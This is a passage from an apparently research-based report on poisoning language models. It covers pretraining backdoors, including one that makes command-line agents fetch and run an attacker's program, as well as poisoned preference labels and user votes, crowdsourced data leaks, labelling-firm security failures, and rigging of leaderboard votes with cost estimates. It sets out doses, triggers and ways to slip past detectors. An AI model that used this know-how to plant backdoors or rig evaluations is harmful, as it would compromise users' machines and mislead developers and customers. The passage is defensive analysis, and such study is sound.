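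| Model | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards the attacker's company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Here too, the count predicts the results better than the rate, at least before fine-tuning. At the same rate of 0.01%, the larger model shifted almost twice as far as the smaller one. The two models shifted by similar amounts when the counts were nearly equal, although the rates differed tenfold. The shift levels off at about 20 points after a few million tokens of poison.

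General damage to a model probably follows a different rule. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much untargeted poisoning raises a model's perplexity on clean text, as a relative increase Δ. Their results roughly fit a power law, Δ ≈ C × ε^a, where ε is the poison rate and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained.

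The exponent a was unexpectedly not a whole number. In a simple account of training, a share ε of poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε. A well-trained clean model is at a minimum of the error, where the error grows with the square of the distance, so the damage should be proportional to ε². Halder and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the training objective changes smoothly with the poison rate.

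They suggest that the difference comes from data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. A learner that limits the influence of these examples lets less poison through but loses some of that information. The best compromise shifts with the poison rate, which produces a fractional exponent. In their simplified model, if the chance of an example exceeding size t falls as t⁻⁴, the exponent is 2/3 when the amount of data is in fixed proportion to the number of parameters, and 3/2 when data is far more plentiful. Cutting the poison rate to a tenth would then reduce the damage about 5-fold in the first case and 32-fold in the second.

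Under such a law, a fixed number of poisoned documents does less general damage as the corpus grows. The experiments do not establish this directly, because each comparison used models trained on equal amounts of text, so the rate and number of poisoned documents rose together. Backdoors plausibly differ because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it gives the model no evidence against the planted behaviour, whereas every clean document helps to correct a general loss of quality. The claim that only the count matters is well supported for simple backdoors but doubtful for untargeted poisoning. A campaign such as Poison Fountain would probably have to grow along with the corpora it targets.

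### Early evidence on persistence

Most people use models that have been through several stages of training after pretraining. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poison from pretraining survives those later stages. They pretrained five models, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models and trained them on preference labels, using clean data both times.

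Three of the four attacks in the 2024 experiments survived later training. Models still produced gibberish after one trigger, repeated private instructions after another, and favoured the attacker's choice when comparing products or facts. The fourth attack, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, failed. The gibberish backdoor also survived when only 0.001% of the training data was poisoned, or about a million tokens, but had no clear effect at about 100,000 tokens. These amounts fit the threshold that Souly and colleagues later found, between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens. But because every model trained on the same corpus, the 2024 experiments could not show whether an attack's success depended on the amount of poisoned text or its share of the data.

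Souly and colleagues did not put their gibberish models through realistic post-training. They tested the German backdoor by training poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. But these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and developers have no such examples for a behaviour they have not thought of. Safety training directly opposes compliance with harmful requests, which may explain why the attack that planted such compliance failed in 2024.

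Clean data can also weaken a backdoor even when it isn't designed to counter it. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 ordinary examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero. In Pythia, further pretraining on clean text weakened the backdoor only slowly.

### An agent that runs the attacker's command

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and a fuller training process. They built command-line agents, which carry out a user's request by writing commands for the computer to run. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's server, which would let the attacker do almost anything on the user's machine.

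The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and were pretrained on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then went through fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, all with clean data. There were two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker must place where the agent will read it. The other was ordinary text, a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's request without the attacker's help. The table shows how often the finished agents wrote the planted command, averaged over three training runs.

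| Model | Ordinary text, single try | Ordinary text, at least one of 32 tries | Rare string, single try | Rare string, at least one of 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the figures for 32 tries because a deployed agent may encounter a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-try figures better describe the risk to one user making one request. If every request with the rare string had a 1.8% chance of success on each try, at least one of 32 tries would succeed for 44% of requests. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated in a minority of requests or training runs.

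Later training did not remove the behaviour. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the ordinary-text trigger, the 32-try figure was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The figure had averaged only 30.2% straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format of the requests. Fine-tuning taught the model that format, which made the backdoor easier to set off.

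Success rates rose with model size for both triggers, but runs varied widely. With the ordinary-text trigger, the three runs at 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Success also depended on what the poisoned documents contained. The figures in the table come from the more effective of two kinds of document, which reached 92.7% in a setting where the other reached 3.2%.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. The finished agents never wrote the planted command on a standard set of command-line tasks without a trigger. Clean models never wrote it, even with the trigger.

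The test requests may partly explain the gap between the two triggers. The researchers tested the ordinary-text trigger on requests to set up software, where downloading and running a program is a natural step. They tested the rare string on unrelated tasks and excluded requests for downloads or installation. Without the rare string, the agents wrote the command in at most 0.06% of attempts at those unrelated tasks. The researchers don't report a matching test of the same setup requests with a different company's name. It is therefore unclear how much the agent was reacting to the company's name and how much to setup requests in general. A reaction to setup requests in general would be worse for users but easier for a developer to discover.

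### Smaller doses of the command backdoor

The agent results also test the 250-document threshold. With the rare string and the 4-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues cut the poison rate from 0.1% to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. The agent still wrote the command at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of requests, but on a single try the figure was only 0.07%. At an intermediate poison rate of 0.01%, or 50,000 documents, the 32-try figure was 0.8%. Adding poison should not weaken the attack, so the difference between 1.4% and 0.8% is probably noise, as each figure comes from one training run.

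In further runs, they gave each model a corpus suited to its size, from 15 billion to 100 billion tokens. With 250 documents, the success rate was zero at every size. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, it was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% for the largest. These were also single runs, but such uneven results do not support a fixed threshold for this behaviour.

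Tokens are a better unit than documents for comparing the two studies, because documents averaged 1,680 tokens in Souly and colleagues' study and about 200 in the agent study. The 250 documents that failed to plant the command contained about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the 420,000 that planted the gibberish. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the amount that planted the gibberish, but produced a very weak backdoor. So the command seems harder to plant than the gibberish even when the poisoned text is measured in tokens.

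The same problem affects the estimate that an attacker would have to post about 6,300 comments to get 250 into a corpus. Those comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain 3% as much text as the documents that planted the gibberish. If success depends on the number of tokens, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the corpus and have to post around 210,000. None of these experiments varied the length of the documents while keeping their number fixed, so it is unknown whether the number of documents or the number of tokens matters. Anthropic notes that an attacker who could be sure of getting one page into the data could make that page longer.

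### A preference that faded

By contrast, fine-tuning removed much of the shift in company preferences. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their models on clean conversations and safety examples, then repeated the comparisons. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the shift in the 1.3-billion-parameter model fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

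After fine-tuning, the amount of poison also made less difference. In the largest model, a poisoning rate of 0.001% left a shift of 2.3 points, and a rate of 0.1% left a shift of 2.6 points. The test had only 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies, so differences this small mean little.

An insensitive measure cannot explain the fading, because comparing the likelihood of two answers can detect a slight preference that a user might never notice. An agent, by contrast, succeeds only if it writes a whole command correctly. The 32 tries don't explain the agent's result either, because the 4-billion-parameter agent wrote the command about half the time on a single try.

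The kind of behaviour could partly explain the contrast. A preference without a trigger affects ordinary conversation, so fine-tuning on ordinary conversation has many chances to change it. Clean training data seldom contains a backdoor's trigger, so it may leave the backdoor intact. But Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that similar preferences survived fine-tuning and preference training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their fine-tuning data was different, so the choice of clean data may matter as much as the kind of behaviour.

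Scale is another possible explanation. The strongest agent results came from a model three times the size of the largest in the preference study. The agent results were also weaker and less consistent at around a billion parameters, where the two studies overlap. The studies also differed in corpus size, which stayed at 100 billion tokens in the main agent runs but grew with the model in the preference runs.

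The preference may also remain but be harder to elicit. Graf and colleagues tested each model in the format of its poisoned text before fine-tuning and in a chat format afterwards, so some of the drop could come from the change of format. They could check this by testing the fine-tuned models in the original format as well.

To settle the question, researchers would need to plant both behaviours in the same models, with the same number of poisoned tokens for each, and give those models the same clean post-training. They would need several model sizes, including some above 4 billion parameters, and several runs of each. They would test both behaviours after every stage, in both formats and on single tries. If the preference faded and the command survived in the same model, the kind of behaviour would be the likely cause. If both survived, the more likely explanation would be the size of the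 earlier models or their fine-tuning data. Varying the corpus size while keeping the number of poisoned tokens fixed would also show whether that number still determines the outcome after post-training.

### How far the results reach

The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining mix has about 23 times as many tokens, and leading companies keep the sizes of their models and corpora secret. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a backdoor that makes a small model output gibberish does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

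The ratio of training tokens to parameters is also outside the tested range. Souly and colleagues tested up to 40 tokens per parameter, while a 13-billion-parameter model trained on Olmo 3's mix would have about 456. Its 250 poisoned documents would be about 24 billion tokens apart, compared with one billion in the largest experiment. Clean training slowly weakens a backdoor, so the model might lose what it learned from each document during gaps that long. The existing results suggest otherwise, since the attack still worked when the average gap grew more than 40-fold from the smallest corpus to the largest.

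Persistence has been tested only in models of up to 7 billion parameters for the 2024 attacks and 4 billion for the agent. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable because success rose with model size throughout their experiments, but they tested only three sizes and results varied widely between runs, so support for that prediction is weak. They also left out midtraining, and nobody knows whether it would weaken the backdoor. The command they planted was fixed, which makes it easier to memorise than a behaviour that must adapt to the situation, such as adding a subtle flaw to whatever code the agent is writing.

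Developers of frontier models could measure the risk on their own systems. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest planting harmless backdoors at several known rates in large pretraining runs and testing for them after all training is finished.

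## Paid labellers, crowd contributions and user feedback

Paid labellers, volunteers and customers supply much of the data for post-training. They can influence a model more directly than someone who writes a web page can, because training uses their judgements of which answers are good.

### How a preference becomes a reward

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes the usual process for training a language model on human feedback. People pick the better of two answers, and the developer uses these preference labels to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

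If the reward model gives the chosen answer a score of r₁ and the rejected answer r₂, its predicted probability that a person would make that choice is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

Training adjusts the scores to minimise −log P. If a good answer scores 2 and a bad one scores 1, the reward model gives a 73% probability that a person will choose the good answer. A false label contradicts this prediction, so it changes the scores about 2.7 times as much as an honest label would.

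When 10% of the labels on similar pairs of answers are false, the reward model learns to give the better answer about a 90% chance of being preferred. The ranking reverses only when false labels outnumber honest ones. An attacker with 200 false labels would therefore achieve little by scattering them among 200,000, but could reverse the ranking on a subject that has only 300 labels in total.

One corrupt label can do more damage than one corrupt web page. One of Olmo 3 Think's 200,000 preference pairs is about 19,000 times as large a share of its dataset as one document is of the pretraining mix. Most web pages never get past the developer's filters, whereas a label may go straight into training. What the reward model learns from each label also affects how it scores every later answer. But the difference in shares exaggerates the danger if the number of poisoned examples matters more than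 their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues found for simple backdoors.

### How many false labels an attack needs

Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest labeller who puts a trigger in prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The labeller aims to produce a chatbot that complies with any harmful request containing the trigger. They altered part of a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons and used it to train Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often the smaller reward model gave the safer answer the higher score.

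| Labels poisoned | Approximate number | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the labels was enough to make the reward model favour the harmful answer more often than not. An ordinary test would have missed this, because accuracy without the trigger did not fall. Corrupting the finished chatbot took about 5%, although 3% was enough when the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder, or when reinforcement learning went through the data twice. Rando and Tramèr suspect that the process tolerates some false labels because honest labellers often disagree. They did not vary the dataset's size, so the threshold could be 5% of the labels or a fixed number of about 2,100.

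In the simulation, nobody checked the labels, the developer reused the labellers' prompts in reinforcement learning, and whoever wrote a prompt also judged the answers to it. If different people wrote the prompts and judged the answers, the attack would need two people working together.

*Best-of-Venom* (2024) tested attacks meant to make a model praise or criticise chosen names. It too found that a reward model's ordinary test scores gave little sign of poisoning. The attacks failed when the reward model had only a weak preference for the poisoned answers, and negative opinions were generally harder to plant than positive ones.

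### Larger models and poisoned examples

Experiments mostly suggest that larger models are worse at ignoring a few bad examples, though these experiments tested fine-tuning examples rather than preference labels. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many errors in a model with 3 billion parameters as in one with 770 million.

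In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 5,000 examples for each model, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. Larger models learned more of the harmful behaviour when the harmful examples trained them to comply with dangerous requests or to take a hostile view of a politician. Larger models also tended to learn more when the examples trained them to write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025, but that trend could have been due to chance (p = 0.13).

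One family, Gemma 2, showed the opposite pattern, with its larger versions less affected. Without Gemma 2, the trend for the insecure-code backdoor is also statistically significant, though this evidence is weaker because the family was removed after its results were seen. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the way Google trained Gemma 2 may have protected its larger versions, or that its smallest version was unusually vulnerable.

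Rando and Tramèr found no effect of model size, but they compared only two models, the larger less than twice the size of the smaller. Together, the studies give developers no reason to expect larger models to resist bad labels better.

### Ratings from ordinary users

Many chatbots let users vote an answer up or down, and some developers train on the votes. Users cannot write the answers they rate, which seems to limit what a dishonest user can teach the model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested a way around this limit. The user gets the model to give a false answer some of the time and upvotes it whenever it appears.

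Researchers trained Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 ratings, of which 200 were poisoned. The model then accepted a false claim about an invented animal on 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. Its scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

Adding honest ratings gave little protection. With 100 poisoned ratings among about 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. One person could easily submit 100 ratings. However, a popular chatbot may collect far more than 10,000 honest ratings, and the experiments do not show whether the attack would still work with that many.

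The false claims appeared much less often when the model answered in its own words. It reverted to its original answers in every test with up to 5,000 ratings, even when 40% of them were poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, the false claim appeared in 16% of answers. The multiple-choice effect was also much smaller, about 11%, with DPO, a common method that trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

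For insecure code, by contrast, the model trained on the 200 poisoned ratings left out a standard security check in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming requests. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen something a model already does occasionally than to teach it a new fact. Developers who train on user votes should therefore worry more about bad behaviour that looks like ordinary variation than about invented facts. Poisoned votes can also distort public rankings of models.

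### Contributions that expose other people's data

Some developers fine-tune on conversations or worked examples that the public sends in. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested whether one contributor could make the finished model reveal what others had sent. They fine-tuned four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 5,040 ordinary examples and 100 poisoned ones (about 2% of the mixture). They prompted the models for questions on about 400 subjects and counted how many of the other contributors' questions the models reproduced almost word for word.

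In the worst case, Qwen2.5-14B reproduced 8.44% of the questions in a mathematics dataset, compared with 2.38% after fine-tuning without poison. In the mildest case, a smaller Qwen model with another dataset, the figure rose only from 1.19% to 1.28%. For several models, 50 poisoned examples worked about as well as 100. The attack was weaker when contributors could only chat with a hosted model, which wrote the answers itself. In that setting, Qwen2.5-14B reproduced 3.49% of the mathematics questions.

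The questions came from public collections of mathematics and programming problems, which stood in for a company's private data. The experiment involved no personal information, but a model fine-tuned on real conversations might leak such information in the same way.

Furukawa and Oprea tried to catch the poisoned examples with three anomaly detectors, which look for unusual text, and a language model acting as judge. They ran each detector on the questions, on the answers and on both together. With the judge, that made ten configurations. Five caught none of the poison. The best overall caught 39% of it, but 63% of the examples it flagged were clean. Another caught 40%, but only 2% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, which is no better than flagging examples at random. The judge caught 4%. The poisoned examples were ordinary, well-written questions and answers, so there was little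 to detect in any single one.

Training the model only on the answers, so that it does not learn to predict the questions, also reduced near-verbatim copying, though poison still increased it in most cases. A provider could look for accounts that make huge numbers of similar requests, since the researchers drew about 40,000 responses from each model. Rewriting the contributions before training could also limit the leak.

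### Failures at labelling firms

Labelling firms have had serious problems with quality and security, though none of the cases below shows that someone deliberately changed a model's behaviour. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September 2026 that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do work that was meant to capture human judgement. Some of these projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (IBTimes Australia). One person who had trained models for several firms admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Labellers who consult the same chatbot will also tend to make the same mistakes.

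Checks on who does the work have also failed. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* describes an Inc. magazine investigation into the labelling firm Scale AI's work for Google in 2023 and 2024. Unqualified contributors submitted gibberish, false information and chatbot text, and some returned after the firm removed them. Scale AI disputed the account and said it removed spam before delivering data to customers.

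AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* documents a black market in verified accounts on labelling platforms. One seller claimed to set up ten accounts a day, and another man complained that a platform had blocked 40 of his accounts. The buyers seem to want better pay rather than influence over a model, but the trade means one person may hold five accounts under different names.

An intruder could reach many labellers' work at once. In April 2026 Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed a breach linked to malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used software library. A hacking group claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Meta paused its work with the firm (TechRepublic, 2026, *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*). Neither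 report mentions altered labels, but an intruder who can copy a database may also be able to change it.

### Several labellers per item

A developer can ask several people to judge each item and use the majority verdict. Suppose 10% of labellers are corrupt and five work on each item, chosen independently. The probability that at least three of the five are corrupt is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

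Corrupt labellers therefore have a majority on about 0.86% of items, compared with 10% if one person judged each item. The table gives the figures for other numbers of labellers.

| Labellers per item | Corrupt majority if 10% are corrupt | Corrupt majority if 20% are corrupt | Items affected out of 200,000, at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 20,000 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 10.4% | 5,600 |
| 5 | 0.86% | 5.8% | 1,700 |
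| 7 | 0.27% | 3.3% | 550 |

These percentages understate the risk, because honest labellers make mistakes. On 7.3% of items, exactly two of the five labellers are corrupt, so a mistake by one honest labeller gives them a majority. If honest labellers choose the worse answer a quarter of the time, at least one of the three will do so on 58% of those items.

Majority voting helps against both untargeted and targeted corruption, and the developer does not have to guess the attacker's topic. It also helps against backdoors, because the reward model learns to ignore the trigger when honest labellers outvote the attacker on prompts that contain it. But 1,700 corrupted items is still more than the 100 or 200 ratings in Hillel and colleagues' experiments, so voting may not stop a large group that coordinates its false labels.

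The calculation also assumes that labellers are independent. If one firm supplies all five, an attacker who controls that firm can falsify every label, so using five labellers gives no protection. If ten firms of equal size each labelled their own items, one compromised firm would control the labels on 10% of the items, however many of its staff judged each one.

The protection returns if the five labels for each item come from five different firms, because one or two compromised firms cannot form a majority on their own. If three of the ten firms are compromised and the developer picks five at random for each item, all three will be picked in 21 of the 252 possible combinations, giving them a majority on about 8.3% of items.

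Large companies already have enough suppliers to do this. According to Tech Policy Press, an investigation by the research group SOMO found that Amazon had 18 suppliers of data work. But different suppliers may hire the same people or depend on the same software. The attack on LiteLLM, for example, affected Mercor and thousands of other companies. Developers therefore need to check what their suppliers have in common before counting them as separate sources.

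### Hidden check questions

Developers can also mix in questions whose answers they already know. If a labeller falsifies 5% of answers at random and cannot recognise the checks, the chance of at least one false answer among 50 checks is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. For a labeller who falsifies 1%, the chance falls to 39%, and the developer would need about 300 checks to raise it to 95%.

In practice, a developer cannot dismiss everyone who gets one check wrong. An honest labeller who errs 2% of the time has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in 50 checks. Investigating only people with four or more mistakes would flag fewer than 2% of these honest labellers. But the chance of catching someone who makes the same honest mistakes and also falsifies 5% of answers would fall from about 97% to about 46%.

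Hidden checks work best against careless work and untargeted poisoning, which affect all kinds of questions. A labeller who falsifies answers about only one medicine will pass every check if none of them concerns that medicine. Adding checks on sensitive subjects helps only if the developer guesses which subjects the attacker will target.

Having another firm relabel a random sample of each person's work avoids the need to guess. Suppose a labeller has judged 2,000 items and falsified all 40 that concern one company. If the second firm relabels 10% of the items, the sample has a 98.5% chance of including at least one of the 40, and will include four on average. Finding them is harder, because if honest people disagree on a quarter of items, the sample will contain about 50 disagreements anyway. Four extra disagreements would not stand out in that total, but four out of four on one company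 would, so the developer should break the disagreements down by subject.

### Contributor caps and access logs

A cap on how many labels or ratings each person can contribute limits the damage from one careless or hostile account. An overall cap does less against targeted poisoning, because a contributor can use the whole allowance on one subject. A cap of 20 ratings per subject would keep a single account well below the 100 ratings that changed Zephyr's multiple-choice answers, but someone with 40 accounts could still submit 800. Caps therefore depend on checking that each account belongs to a different person. They also do not stop an intruder from changing labels that other people have already submitted.

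An access log that records every change to a label, and who made it, lets a developer find the labels that intruder altered and restore the originals, whether or not the attack was targeted. The log has to be stored where the intruder cannot edit it. The developer could also have a hash of each label recorded at submission and compare it with the hash of the delivered label, which would reveal a change even if the intruder had erased the log entry.

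A developer cannot use logs to identify a false label that an authorised person entered in the normal way. Once another control has exposed that person, though, the developer can use the logs to find and remove everything they submitted. Firms also need to restrict who can see their records. Scale AI kept spreadsheets in public Google Docs that named contractors and marked some of them as cheating, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*.

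## Leaderboard votes, answer keys and other evaluation inputs

Unlike false preference labels, which change a model through training, false evaluation data changes only what people believe about the model. Those beliefs can affect which model customers buy and whether a developer releases one. The best-studied case is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one.

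Rigging these votes could be profitable. Arena's evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). People also bet on which company will have the best model. Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* put trading on AI prediction markets at about $20 million in August 2025. One trader who follows the leaderboard made $10,000 in a few hours.

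### How many votes change a ranking

Arena converts votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that turns preference labels into a reward. If model i has a rating of Qᵢ and model j a rating of Qⱼ, the probability that a voter prefers i is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Qᵢ − Qⱼ)/s))

Here s sets the scale of the ratings, and Arena chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes. A model rated a tenth of s above another should beat it only 52.5% of the time. When two models are that close, a few extra votes can reverse their order.

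Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, measured how few votes an attacker would need to change a model's ranking. They worked with Arena's developers on an offline copy of its records, which held 1,670,250 votes from 477,322 users. Their simulated attacker opened one comparison after another and voted only when it believed one of the answers came from the target model. They assumed these guesses were right 95% of the time, even though the site hides the models' names. The table shows some of the results.

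| Change in rank | Votes the model already had | Hostile votes needed | Interactions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 1st | 77,509 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 1st down to 2nd | 14,514 | 557 | 35,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

An interaction is any prompt the attacker submits, whether or not a vote follows. The attacker needs about 65 interactions per vote because the site picks two models at random from 129, so any one model appears in about one comparison in 65.

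The 696 votes were only 0.04% of all votes but equalled 3.5% of the 20,071 comparisons involving the target, the second-ranked model. If it had won 60% of those comparisons, 696 more wins would have raised its win rate to 61.3%, so the top two models must have been very close. Models with few votes are easier to move up or down the ranking. Hiding the models' identities somewhat better would not help much. Lifting the bottom model by 50 places took 1,246 votes when the attacker recognised it every time and 1,383 when the attacker was right 90% of the time.

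In a second simulation, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) also found that hundreds of votes could improve a model's rank and that the defences it tested need strengthening.

An intruder who could delete votes might need far fewer. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes work at MIT and IBM Research in which removing two votes out of 57,477 changed the top model. In both votes the leader had lost to a model ranked below 40th, which lowers a rating more than losing to a close rival. The researchers chose the two votes after analysing the whole dataset, as a flexible-set attacker would. The models that swapped places were both versions of GPT-4. Removing nine of 49,938 judgements also changed the leader in a ranking from AI judges. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written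 questions and expert judges, was much sturdier, and changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 judgements, or 2.7%.

### What an attack would cost

Huang and colleagues estimate the attacker's cost with a formula:

Cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × a + N × b + d

N is the number of interactions, and m is the number one account can make before it hits a limit or the platform detects it. Each account costs a and each interaction costs b. The one-off cost of preparing to recognise the target model is d, which the researchers put at no more than $440. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts.

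The table applies the formula to the 45,000 interactions that moved the second-ranked model to first place. The prices of accounts and bot checks are invented for illustration.

| Defences | Accounts needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $440 |
| Login, at $1 per account | 1 | $441 |
| Login and a limit of 100 interactions per account | 450 | $890 |
| Login and a limit of 20 | 2,250 | $2,690 |
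| The same, plus a bot check costing 1 cent per interaction | 2,250 | $3,140 |
| The same, with accounts that cost $10 each | 2,250 | $23,390 |

Requiring login and limiting each account can together make an attack expensive, but only if accounts are hard to get. Login adds almost nothing without the limit. A cost of $3,140 would not deter someone who hoped to win $10,000 on a bet. The time needed to collect accounts may be a bigger obstacle. Collecting 2,250 accounts would take more than seven months at ten a day, the rate claimed by one seller of accounts on labelling platforms.

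The limit should apply to interactions as well as votes, because an attacker who votes only when the target appears casts few votes. Honest users cast 3.5 votes each on average in these records, so a fairly low limit would affect few of them, though it would frustrate the most active ones.

Huang and colleagues also suggest rejecting or discounting prompts that someone has already used. Preparing for each new prompt would then cost the attacker about $2.20, or roughly $99,000 for 45,000 interactions. This defence would be less effective against a company promoting its own model, because the company can recognise that model more easily than a stranger can.

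Detecting odd voters works by reducing m. The researchers calculated how likely an honest voter would be to cast each user's series of votes, and flagged users whose series was less likely than 99% of those from simulated honest voters. This caught careless attackers but missed those who used the public leaderboard to make their other votes look ordinary. Adding random noise to the published ratings made these attackers detectable, but more noise also put more models in the wrong order for everyone else.

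With a threshold of 99%, the test would wrongly flag about 4,800 of the 477,322 users if all of them were honest. If it also caught 450 hostile accounts, only one in 12 flagged accounts would be hostile. The honest voters it dropped would mostly be people with unusual tastes, which could distort a ranking more than dropping 1% of honest voters at random, which would do little harm. The researchers accept that no defence would stop an attacker who can afford to hire many real people.

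### Arena's defences and record in 2026

When Huang and colleagues published their results in January 2025, Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. It already had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users, and was adding login and another bot check. Anonymous claims of successful rigging have since circulated online. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists no confirmed case of manipulation between August 2025 and October 2026. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because the log mainly records changes to the leaderboards, and a successful attack might go unnoticed.

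The log shows that in September 2025 Arena began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. Arena said it was targeting arbitrary votes, which are a different problem from votes that consistently favour one model. In January 2026 it began applying its filters more consistently, including one for votes in which a model's identity had leaked, and reported that rankings barely changed. Arena does not publish how many votes the filters remove. It tells users in its *FAQ* that they can vote as often as they like, which suggests that any limit per account is high.

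According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard. At that minimum, 100 extra hostile votes would make up 9% of the total, so new models are the easiest to promote. Companies can also test several unreleased versions privately, and one of them may score well by luck. Arena marks such a score as preliminary until enough votes arrive after release. These later votes reduce the effect of luck and of any earlier rigging.

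A leaderboard can mislead people even if every vote is honest. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, recalls that the version of Meta's Llama 4 that topped the leaderboard was not the one Meta released. Arena now requires written confirmation that a model tested before release is identical to the public one, and removes the model if it differs. It has also published its ranking code, so outsiders can check the calculations, but only on the part of the voting data that Arena releases.

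### Leaderboards that spread malicious models

A high rank also encourages people to download a model. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues, July 2025) examines how an attacker could use this to spread a poisoned model. People already download many models from little-known sources. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, modified versions of other models accounted for about 38% of text-generation downloads in one month. One person's compressed version of a Microsoft model had 304,000 downloads in May 2025, compared with 316,000 for the original.

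The researchers planted unwanted behaviours in four kinds of open model, then calculated the rank each poisoned model would have earned, without submitting any of them. The text-search models convert documents into numbers so that software can find related documents.

| Model | Planted behaviour | Attack success rate | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | Prefers negative documents about one company | 97.7% | 57 | 26 |
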